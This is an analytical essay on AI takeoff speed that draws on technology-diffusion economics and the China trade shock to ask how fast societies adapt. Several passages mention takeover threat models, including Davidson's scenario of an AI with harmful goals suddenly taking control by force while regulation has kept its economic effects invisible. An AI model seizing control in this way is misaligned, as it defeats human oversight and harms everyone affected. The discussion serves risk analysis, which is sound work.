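# How fast societies adapt, and what that implies for arguments about AI takeoff speed

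## Takeoff speed and the assumption about adaptation

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers define it by influence instead. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. How long takeoff will last is a central dispute among people who study the risks of AI. Those who expect it to take decades tend to think that workers, firms and governments will cope, while those who expect it to take days tend to think that there will be no time to adapt.

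Both expectations compare how fast AI improves with how fast society adjusts. Writers on takeoff have studied the first in detail, with models of computing power and research effort. They have mostly taken the second for granted, although economists have studied it for decades in towns that lost their factories to imports, factories that switched from steam to electricity, and offices that bought computers.

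### Bostrom's three speeds

The idea that takeoff might be short goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine far better than any person at such work could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Good's argument and expects AI to pass the human level without stopping there.

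As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the book's fourth chapter, sets it out, Bostrom's model of takeoff is a single equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to grow once AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and attention, and then because the AI starts to do most of the work itself, a point he calls "crossover". Recalcitrance may well fall, because a project can buy more hardware and a system that has learned to read can take in much of what people have written. Bostrom therefore thinks a takeoff of years or less is likely, though a longer one remains possible. The summary's author is not persuaded, and mainly doubts that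 heavy investment would lead to explosive growth before crossover.

The equation is about the machine's growth. Neither term measures how quickly people outside the project start using the system or guarding against it.

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom then sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff gives people adequate time to adapt and respond. A moderate one leaves some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or build new institutions for it. In a fast one, people can neither adapt nor respond, and their fate depends on the preparations they made beforehand. Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) similarly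 says that if takeoff is rapid, nobody can correct the AI once takeoff begins, so the original design has to be right.

No legislature does anything new in an afternoon, and most can do something in fifty years, so neither extreme needs research. The cases in between are harder, and much of the present disagreement is about them. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes two views that Bostrom would call moderate: a "fast" view, on which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating AI research, and a "slow" view, on which the world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.

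Other writers define fast and slow takeoff differently. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, counts a takeoff lasting months as fast and one lasting years as slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI systems approach and surpass human intelligence, from "impact takeoff", the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to its having a transformative one. If AI improves very quickly but regulation and safety worries keep it out of the economy, and those barriers come down over many decades, capabilities takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. Impact takeoff can also be fast while capabilities takeoff is slow, if each new generation of AI spreads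 with less delay than the one before. Impact takeoff depends partly on how fast societies adapt. Davidson thinks it is probably the more important of the two, and harder to forecast because more things influence it.

### Three meanings of "society adapts"

Electricity and computing are *general-purpose technologies*, meaning that most of the economy uses them and they lead to further inventions. Writers looking for precedents for AI usually turn to these technologies. But "society adapted to electricity" could mean at least three things, and an argument about takeoff may depend on only one of them.

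Adaptation could mean that people took up the technology, which is called *adoption*. A law firm that buys an AI research tool has adopted it. The spread of adoption through an economy over time is called *diffusion*.

Adaptation could mean that workers and firms reorganise around the technology. A law firm, for example, changes what it teaches its junior staff, how it checks their work and what it bills for. Arvind Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, from a project with Sayash Kapoor, likewise list early adoption and adaptation as separate stages.

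Adaptation could also mean that public bodies contain the harm. Courts decide who is liable when an AI tool invents a precedent, and governments support clerks who lose their jobs. *Adaptation* properly covers both reorganisation and protection, since it includes every change in skills, organisation, law and habit by which people gain from a technology or limit its harm.

Adoption, reorganisation and protection can move at very different speeds, as ChatGPT shows. OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND. Reorganisation was much harder to find. The review cites research on Danish workers that found minimal effects on the wider economy through early 2024, more than a year after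 the release. In the spring of 2026, economists were still arguing over whether AI had begun to show up in American productivity and employment figures, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Teddy Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. On protection, the paper still counts liability for an AI system's consequential errors among the unresolved questions, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

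The two-month figure is a favourable measure of adoption speed, because signing up for a website is about the easiest form of adoption. People who expect slow diffusion reply that the proper measure is deep integration into the economy. Their objection is fair, and it is also why these meanings of adoption should be kept separate, since the same society can look quick or slow depending on whether one counts users or reorganised firms.

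### Three arguments that depend on speed

The first argument is that *slow adoption makes takeoff slow*. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" takes this position. Electricity and computers took decades to change how firms work, and the adoption of AI depends on the same firms, regulators and habits, so its effects on the world will also take decades, however quickly laboratories make progress. This argument holds only if adoption and reorganisation are slow, and stay slow for AI.

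The second is that *weaker AI will transform the economy before stronger AI arrives*. Before anyone builds a powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse version that is nearly as useful. So by the time AI far exceeds human ability, earlier systems will already have changed the world, and nobody will be taken by surprise. For this to happen, firms must adopt AI fast enough to put each generation to serious use before the next one replaces it.

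The third is that *a gradual takeoff leaves time to adapt*. If AI improves over years rather than days, people will see problems while they are still small. They can then study and debate them, and put safeguards in place before the dangerous systems exist. This holds only if protective responses keep pace with AI. That would be harder under *asymmetric acceleration*, in which AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up the institutions that have to respond.

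People often offer the first two of these together as reasons to expect a slow takeoff, but they conflict, because one depends on firms being slow to use AI and the other on firms being quick. The conflict is easy to miss because "slow" has a different meaning in each. When firms are slow to use AI, it means decades of fairly ordinary change. When they are quick, it has Christiano's sense, in which the world economy grows several times faster than it does today.

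The claim that societies will have time to adapt is compatible with either fast or slow adoption of AI, since adopting AI and protecting against its harms could happen at different speeds. But the claim needs its own evidence, and the usual evidence for slow adoption may count against it. If courts, licensing boards and legislatures are slow enough to hold AI back for decades, they may also be slow to write new safeguards.

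Inertia sometimes protects a society. A licensing rule that keeps AI from practising medicine, for example, slows adoption and prevents harm without anyone having to act. But it doesn't protect against dangers that arise inside an AI laboratory or from people who ignore the rule.

### Slow institutions as a reason for calm and for alarm

People on both sides of the debate cite slow institutions. Tawil sorts opinion about AI and jobs into camps, including the "patient" and the "alarmed". The "patient" expect AI to take at least several decades to spread, because redesigning workflows and organisations is messy. They conclude that dramatic policy is premature, and favour a "wait and see" approach with better data and targeted improvements to social programmes. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. They also fear that policymakers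 will not help, because policymakers failed to protect, retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots and foreign trade took their jobs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends this worry well beyond jobs. It argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions on, for example, the rights of digital beings far faster than human institutions can normally make them, with no time for slow trial and error.

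People who counsel patience and people who are alarmed could both be right about institutions, because the first group is talking mainly about firms and the second mainly about governments. Slow firms delay the disruption and slow governments delay the relief, so the difference between the two delays is what matters for workers. "Wait and see" therefore assumes that once harm becomes visible, the response will move fast enough to overtake it.

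The calm reading has a further weakness for dangers beyond the labour market, because slow adoption makes AI progress harder to see. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories while the economy changes little, and note that some people find it particularly worrying because outsiders would see so little of what was happening. Davidson gives an extreme version, in which regulation keeps AI from having almost any economic effect until an AI system with harmful goals suddenly takes control by force. In that scenario, growth statistics would look reassuring until the takeover.

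Gradual change does not guarantee attention either. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* grants that a slow takeoff would let people experiment with weaker systems first, but suggests that researchers would probably take each small step without weighing its risks.

### Why the premise usually goes unstated

One reason is that, as Sarma and colleagues observe, computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Together, their forecasts imply that adaptation will take about fifteen years, but neither of them has had to defend that assumption.

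Cotra's explanation is that agreement about when human-level AI will arrive has hidden a disagreement about what happens afterwards. A decade ago, people argued over whether it was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe expect it within ten years, or say it is already here. Cotra suspects they doubt that it will change the physical world quickly. Two people can now both predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the mental work people do, by 2030 and still expect quite different changes to follow.

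A definition can also hide the assumption about adaptation. Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time from AI that could "readily" automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. This is a reasonable way to define a capability, but a reader who sees only the resulting forecast could easily mistake it for a forecast of what firms will do. Davidson is open about this, and warns that the report's measures of economic impact leave out various possible delays.

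Davidson also makes the assumption in passing. To explain why one measure of takeoff ends when the economy is growing by 20 per cent a year, he says that people would probably be struggling to keep up at that rate. They might be, but he gives no evidence about how fast people adapt.

Whether society has "time to adapt" also depends on how the time available compares with the time adaptation takes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI risk, records one as "Without fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate, and respond". This leaves out how long observing, debating and responding take. Five years would be enough if they take two years, but not if they take twenty. Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrived. The extra time would be better than none, but whether it would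 be enough depends on how long people take to absorb a change of that size, and the nearest evidence comes from much smaller changes.

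## How the speed of adjustment is defined and measured

Economists and historians have timed many past technological changes, but "it took forty years" can mean at least four things, depending on when the researcher starts and stops counting.

| Quantity | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | someone invents a technology | a given country first uses it |
| Spreading time | 10% of its eventual users have it | 90% of them have it |
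| Productivity delay | someone invents it, or firms first use it | productivity starts to grow noticeably faster |
| Recovery time | a shock harms people or a place | they have regained a stated share of what they lost |

Steam power shows how much the choice of measure matters. British firms were running James Watt's engines within a few years of his invention, so the adoption lag was short, but the productivity delay was very long. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. An IMF article (2025) attributes the delay partly to the industries that used steam, which were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity noticeably. It adds that the full gains came only after a broad reorganisation, in which workers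 moved into factories. Crafts also notes that steam realised its potential only with high-pressure engines, after 1850, so part of the delay reflects the time needed to improve the engines and has little to do with how fast people adapt.

Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a long delay between the inventions behind steam, electrification and computing and the productivity growth that followed. But Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, calls the delay substantial only for steam and electricity.

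Recovery time need not track any of the other three. A town whose main employer closes might need thirty years to regain its old employment rate, even if the machine or the imports that closed the plant spread in five. Recovery time is a kind of *adjustment time*, the time an outcome takes to close a stated share of the gap that a shock opened. The share has to be stated because the last tenth of a gap can take longer to close than the first half.

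### How long a technology takes to spread

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn through the American states and found that adoption followed an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Many technologies have since followed a similar path. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, published by the United Nations agency WIPO, attributes the slow start to people cautiously waiting to see how early users fare.

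The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that the share approaches, $t_0$ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and $k$ is the rate of spread. Rearranging gives

$$k(t - t_0) = \ln\frac{s}{K - s}$$

At 90 per cent of the ceiling the right-hand side is $\ln 9$, or about 2.197, and at 10 per cent it is $-\ln 9$. The time between the two is therefore

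$$t_{90} - t_{10} = \frac{2\ln 9}{k} \approx \frac{4.39}{k}$$

If $k$ is 0.32 a year, a product takes about 14 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, and if $k$ doubles it takes about 7. Adoption by American households sped up by roughly that much after the war. Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000) covers 31 electrical goods sold between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5 per cent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to cover the same range, and one that reached 5 per cent in 1980 took 6.9. Rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and a different mix of products explained almost all the variation in speed, and no trend remained after the study allowed for them. These factors can explain the acceleration without supposing that people had become more open to new things.

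The choice of 10 and 90 per cent is a convention. *The 'b's' Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that other common definitions of the rapid phase amount to choosing different percentages. One runs from about 21 to 79 per cent, which makes the measured duration 40 per cent shorter for the same curve. The 10-to-90 range also leaves out the early years, even though getting from 1 to 10 per cent on a logistic curve takes slightly longer than getting from 10 to 50.

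A bigger limitation is that the curve counts users but ignores how much they use the technology. WIPO points out that even if half of all firms have adopted a technology, the economic effect may be small because most adopters may barely use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve tends to disappear once the amount of use is included. The 4.39/$k$ formula therefore measures adoption and can't be used to measure reorganisation.

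### Adoption lags across countries

The best-known estimates of adoption lags come from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. Their 2010 paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates of first use, which nobody recorded for most countries, from the shape of later use. In their model, a country that takes up a technology begins with a few versions of it, and each further version adds less than the one before, so use climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The 2008 draft of their paper represents this with the term $\ln(t - T)$, where $T$ is the year of adoption. If, after allowing for income, use is still flattening quickly in one country when it has nearly settled into a steady trend in another,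 the first country must have started later.

Comin and Hobijn fitted the curve to American data, kept the American trend, and then found the $T$ that best fit every other country. For steam and motor merchant ships, the method gives a $T$ of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag is 25 years.

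The method often fails, and in the draft it gave usable estimates for only 836 of 1,278 pairs of country and technology. In most of the failures, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. The usable lags average 47 years and vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years, but they shrank steadily over time. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption began speeding up long before computers.

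Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They also estimated how intensively each country used a technology once it had arrived. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich countries in arrival dates but fell further behind in how intensively they used the technologies.

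The newest estimates come from WIPO economists. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks, electric cars, wind and solar power, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years. The table lists some of the lags included in that average and the event from which each is measured.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Average lag in years |
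|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First US steamboat patent, 1788 | 119 |
| Cars | Daimler's first motor vehicle, 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

### Why counting from invention misleads

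The lags in the table start at different stages. Solar power's starts in a laboratory, the electric car's starts with a prototype, and 4G's starts when customers could buy it. Starting 4G's lag at the first laboratory work would make it longer, and starting the electric car's at the first mass-market model would make it much shorter, but neither change would add information about how fast people adapt.

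A lag measured from invention includes the years before there was anything worth adopting. WIPO reproduces International Energy Agency figures that separate the time from prototype to market from the time needed to win the first 1 per cent of the market. Solar panels in Germany took 29 years to reach the market and 25 to win 1 per cent of it. Direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took 62 years and 8 years in the United States. The 62 years are not evidence that American steelmakers were slow to adopt the process, because it was not yet on the market.

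Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer goods with a longer gap between development and launch took longer to reach peak sales. This may be because the same factors make a product hard to bring to market and hard to sell.

The very short lags for recent technologies need just as much care. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years. The mobile figures count people within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The method also accepts estimates of adoption up to ten years before invention, a wide margin when the average lag is two years. About a tenth of the 4G estimates put adoption a year or more before the launch. Lags have certainly shortened, since Comin and Hobijn found the same trend without these technologies, but the last few points probably exaggerate it. WIPO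 leaves generative AI out of the estimates because it lacks long-run data.

The average is a poor guide to how quickly firms or regulators in today's rich countries, such as the United States, will respond to AI. More than half of the observations in Fink and colleagues' data concern technologies invented before 1900, and advanced economies typically adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years ahead of the global average.

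### Adjusting to a moving target

The simplest way to set the speed of adjustment against the speed of change is the *partial-adjustment rule*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{T - x}{\tau}$$

Here $x$ is how far society has adapted, $T$ (no longer the adoption year) is how far it would need to adapt to be fully adjusted, and $\tau$ is a time in years, with a larger $\tau$ meaning slower adaptation. At any moment, society is closing the gap between $x$ and $T$ at a rate of $1/\tau$ of the remaining gap per year. If $T$ jumps once and then stays constant, half the gap closes after $0.69\tau$ years and nine tenths after $2.3\tau$ years. If $\tau$ is ten years, those times are about 7 and 23 years.

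We can roughly estimate $\tau$ from real data. In *Five Facts*, Comin and colleagues found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 per cent a year, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of 25 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

Now suppose that $T$ never stops, and grows exponentially at rate $g$. Try a solution in which $x$ is a constant fraction $c$ of $T$. Then $x$ also grows at rate $g$, so $dx/dt = gcT$, and the rule becomes

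$$gcT = \frac{T - cT}{\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{1 + g\tau}$$

If society starts from some other point, the difference fades as $e^{-t/\tau}$, so $x$ always settles at this fraction of its target. With $\tau$ at ten years and a target growing at 2 per cent a year, roughly the pace of an ordinary modern economy, society ends up 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, adapted. With the same $\tau$ and 30 per cent growth, it ends up 1/4, or 25 per cent, adapted. To stay at 83 per cent, people would have to cut $\tau$ from ten years to eight months.

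The gap can also be measured in years. Society today has reached the level that the target had $\ln(1 + g\tau)/g$ years ago, which is 9.1 years at 2 per cent growth and 4.6 years at 30 per cent. The faster-changing society is fewer years behind, even though it is much less well adapted. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures the gap between countries this way, by how many years earlier the United States used each technology as intensively as other countries did. By that kind of measure, Vietnam was 14 years behind in personal computers in 1994. A shrinking lag of this sort is good news only if the technology isn't also changing faster.

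These percentages are illustrations. Nobody has measured $T$ for something like safeguards against AI, and being 25 per cent adapted might be harmless in one field and disastrous in another. But the outcome still depends on $g$ multiplied by $\tau$, so faster change does no damage in this model if adjustment speeds up by the same factor.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats $\tau$ as fixed, but it may shrink when people put more money and attention into a problem. Policy can shrink it too. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80 per cent of the cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa, which WIPO attributes partly to South Africa's streamlined approval process. People can also prepare before a gap opens, whereas the rule assumes they only react. $\tau$ could also grow if problems arrive faster than a court or an agency can deal with them.

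The rule also overestimates the initial speed of adjustment when people first have to learn from one another, as Griliches's farmers did. It predicts that people move fastest just after a shock, when the gap is widest, but in these cases the early years are the slowest.

Finally, some adjustments never finish, although the rule implies that society will catch up if the target stops moving. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as Western countries do, and their model treats that shortfall as permanent. A worker who loses a job at 58 may retire before finding another as good, but the region's employment rate can still return to normal because younger people take the new jobs.

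## Workers and regions after the China trade shock

After 2000, imports from China took over much of the American market for furniture, textiles and home electronics, and many factory towns lost jobs. Economists call this surge in imports the *China trade shock*, and they have followed both the towns and the people who worked in them for almost two decades. On average, the towns regained as many jobs as they had lost, but the workers did not regain their earnings.

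### A shock that levelled off

China began opening its economy to foreign trade and investment in 1992 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. Its share of American manufactured imports levelled off earlier, at 23.4 per cent in 2010 and 23.6 per cent in 2018, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). The share from poorer countries nearby, where Chinese firms had begun moving some production, rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

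The imports continued but stopped growing as a share of the market. In the terms of the partial-adjustment rule, the target jumped and then stayed roughly where it was, so researchers can measure how long the recovery takes. While a shock is still growing, nobody can tell slow adjustment from new damage. The same three economists had that problem in an earlier paper, because its data ended in 2007.

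Before the shock, most economists expected the losses to be mild and widely spread. They thought a furniture worker in North Carolina who lost a job would find another in a different industry or city and end up little worse off than similar workers elsewhere. In one model of the China shock, by Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, workers largely finish moving between industries and regions within thirteen years, by 2013.

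### Comparing more and less exposed places

Autor and colleagues divide the continental United States into 722 *commuting zones*, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They first measure how exposed each zone was to Chinese competition:

$$\Delta IP_i = 100 \times \sum_j s_{ij}\,\frac{\Delta M_j}{Y_j + M_j - X_j}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the share of zone $i$'s workers who were in industry $j$ in 2000, and $\Delta M_j$ is the growth in American imports of that industry's goods from China. The denominator is the initial size of the American market for those goods, measured as domestic output ($Y_j$) plus imports ($M_j$) minus exports ($X_j$). Suppose a tenth of a zone's workers make furniture, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by an amount equal to 20 per cent of the American furniture market. Furniture then adds 2 points to the zone's exposure. Between 2000 and 2012,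 exposure rose by an average of 0.89 points per decade. It rose by 0.51 points in the zone at the 25th percentile and by 1.17 points in the zone at the 75th.

The next step is to see whether more exposed zones did worse:

$$\Delta Y_i = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta IP_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

$\Delta Y_i$ is the change in some outcome, such as the share of adults with jobs, between the start of the period and a later year. $\beta$ is the extra change that goes with each extra point of exposure. The economists estimate it separately for every end year up to 2019, so a recovery would appear as $\beta$ moving back towards zero. The controls include the share of jobs that were in manufacturing at the start, so the economists are comparing places with similar amounts of manufacturing that happened to make different things.

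American imports of Chinese furniture may grow because Chinese factories get better at making it, or because Americans want more furniture of every kind, perhaps to fill new houses. Higher demand would also create jobs in American furniture factories, which would hide some of the damage from Chinese competition. To isolate the import growth that originates in China, Autor and colleagues use an *instrument*, a variable that predicts the imports but should have no other connection with American jobs. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese exports to Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture sales surge in all of these countries as well as in the United States, the cause is probably in China. They estimate $\beta$ using only the part of American import growth that the instrument predicts.

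The instrument would give misleading results if something else, most obviously automation, had hit the same industries in all nine countries at once. But exposure to automation was almost uncorrelated with exposure to Chinese imports across commuting zones, and Autor and colleagues find no sudden acceleration of technology after 2001 that could explain the timing. American productivity growth in fact slowed after 2004.

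### Employment rates stayed down

By 2019, each extra point of exposure had lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by 1.79 points. At the average exposure of 0.89, this is a fall of 1.59 points. Census surveys show a fall of 1.49 points, and Autor and colleagues use the midpoint, 1.54, as their main figure, which is 55 per cent of the total fall in that share. The damage kept growing after imports had levelled off: the fall per point of exposure was 1.45 points by 2007 and 1.90 by 2015.

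Other local employers did not make up the difference. The effect on the overall *employment rate*, the ratio of jobs to working-age people, was worst in 2017, at $\beta$ = −1.91, and had eased only to −1.74 by 2019. With a time constant $\tau$ of ten years, the partial-adjustment rule would have closed about 59 per cent of the gap from 2010 to 2019. In these data, the gap was still widening in 2017, seven years after the shock levelled off.

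Unemployment is a misleading measure of the recovery. The effect on the share of adults who were unemployed peaked in 2011 and was close to zero by 2017, when the employment rate was near its lowest point. Statisticians count people as unemployed only while they are looking for work, and many people in the exposed zones had stopped looking.

Few people moved away. Zones at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 3.9 per cent of their residents aged 25 to 39 relative to zones at the 25th percentile. The effect for people aged 18 to 24 and 40 to 64 was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of foreign-born residents also fell.

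Between 2000 and 2019, income per head grew by 1.76 percentage points less in the zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to the trade shock than in the zone at the 25th. Government transfers offset only a small part of the loss. The gap had been wider in 2015, at about 2.4 points. The 2019 estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the estimates for 2014 to 2018 meet it.

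These averages hide a large difference between places with many graduates and places with few. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5 per cent of zones. In 2000, 43 per cent of working-age people in the Hickory area had factory jobs and about 16 per cent had degrees. Around Raleigh, 17 per cent had factory jobs and 34 per cent had degrees. In zones with few graduates, like Hickory, each point of exposure had lowered the employment rate by 2.47 points by 2019. That is more than the loss of factory jobs alone, so shops and other local businesses must have shed workers too.

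In zones with many graduates, the effect on income per head had faded to about zero by 2016, and the employment rate eventually rose, partly because people left. Each point of exposure reduced the working-age population of these zones by about 9 per cent, and Autor and colleagues find that departures raised the share of people employed outside manufacturing more than new jobs did. Income therefore took about sixteen years to adjust in the better-educated zones, and longer than the data cover in the others.

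### Jobs came back, mostly for other people

The data in the 2021 study showed how many people in a zone had jobs in 2019, but not whether they were the same people who had worked there in 2000. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used linked US Census Bureau records to follow individual workers across employers, industries and commuting zones. The records cover nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states from 2000 to 2019.

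The table shows the effect on a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average, compared with a zone of average exposure. More than a third of manufacturing workers lived in zones with a shock at least this large. The first three rows give changes in the number of jobs, as a percentage of the zone's working-age population in 2000. The last row gives the change in the employment rate, in percentage points.

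| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Manufacturing never recovered, and by 2019 the shock had removed about one manufacturing job in seven. But hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants hired quickly after 2010. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that by 2013 these jobs had made up for the lost factory jobs. Workers in Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro's model also finish moving by 2013. The model's date is about right, but former factory workers took hardly any of the new jobs.

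*Places versus people* breaks the gain of 2.1 points down by where the workers came from:

| Source of the change in jobs, 2000 to 2019 | Contribution in points |
|---|---|
| People who were under 18 in 2000 | +1.68 |
| Adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +1.04 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.58 |
| Fewer workers leaving for other zones | +0.29 |

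The small remainder reflects workers who turned 65. Moves from manufacturing to other industries within a zone do not appear, because they leave the total unchanged. These moves were also rare, at 0.20 points, or 14 per cent of the fall in manufacturing jobs and 6 per cent of the growth in other jobs.

The young entrants were mostly American-born Hispanics, but a substantial minority were immigrants. The adults without a recorded job in 2000 were largely immigrants taking their first job in the United States. Women and graduates also did well. American-born white and Black workers without degrees bore almost all of the net losses.

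The new jobs paid less than the old ones. More than 80 per cent of the lost manufacturing jobs had been in the top two-thirds of the national earnings distribution, while 62 per cent of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third. Graduates took most of the new jobs, so the lower pay is not just the result of less-educated people filling them. All of the net job growth was in industries that pay below-average wages for comparable workers.

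Most people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 stayed in it until they retired, and their pay grew more slowly than that of comparable workers elsewhere. Autor and colleagues find that those who started in the top third of earners had roughly caught up by 2019. Workers who started in the middle third were more likely to lose their jobs or fall into the bottom third, and employment fell sharply among those who started in the bottom third.

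Workers also became less likely to move away, the opposite of what economic theory predicts. The linked records do not show why, but there are several possible explanations. Moving costs money that a family in trouble may not have, and relatives and friends are a reason to stay. Cheaper housing after the shock made it easier to get by without leaving. The places where a furniture worker might look for similar work may also have been losing jobs to the same imports.

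### How jobs could recover while employment rates did not

The 2021 paper found no recovery and the 2025 paper found more jobs than before. These findings are compatible because a zone's employment rate can fall while it gains jobs, if its working-age population grows faster. For example, a zone with 1,000 working-age people and 750 jobs has an employment rate of 75 per cent. If it gains 21 jobs, which matches the 2.1 points in the table, and the rate still falls to 74 per cent, the working-age population must have risen to about 1,042, or by a little over 4 per cent. *Places versus people* estimates that exposure raised the working-age population by about 5 per cent, or by 3 per cent after allowing for earlier population patterns.

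The two papers disagree about population, however. In the 2021 estimates, the working-age population of exposed zones fell slightly if it changed at all, and the number of foreign-born residents clearly fell. In the 2025 estimates, the population grew, and immigrants were among the main reasons. This may be partly because the earlier paper controls for each zone's initial share of immigrants and graduates, among other things, while the later paper's main estimates control only for region and the share of jobs in manufacturing. The rebound in jobs is less certain than it looks, because it came with population growth that the earlier paper does not find.

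The employment rate is lower in both papers, but how long it stays lower is also uncertain. In the linked records, the gap narrowed by about 30 per cent between 2010 and 2019. Under the partial-adjustment rule, this implies a $\tau$ of about 25 years, so half the gap would close in about 17 years. That figure is rough because the 2019 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero in that year.

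The adjustment can be described as having taken thirteen years or as still unfinished, depending also on whether one looks at places or people. The 2025 results are somewhat encouraging for towns hoping to regain their former number of jobs, but a machinist who was 45 in 2000 may retire before pay catches up. Autor and colleagues call the adjustment "generational".

If places adjust mainly by replacing their workers, they can't adjust much faster than new workers arrive. Immigrants can arrive at any time, but children must first reach working age, and the young entrants began to raise employment in exposed zones only about ten years after the shock began. A moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense, lasting months or a few years, would end before this kind of adjustment had properly started.

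### Objections to the estimates

The most common criticism is that the method compares places with one another, so it would miss any effect of Chinese imports on employment that was the same everywhere. The claim that imports explain 55 per cent of the decline in manufacturing therefore depends on assuming that a zone with no exposure would have felt no effect. In a published comment on the 2021 paper, Bertrand questioned how much of the national decline the shock explains, but accepted that it may have done serious, lasting harm to some communities (Bertrand 2021). The economists' own estimates vary with the method and the period. In their 2025 essay, they attribute about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to the shock.

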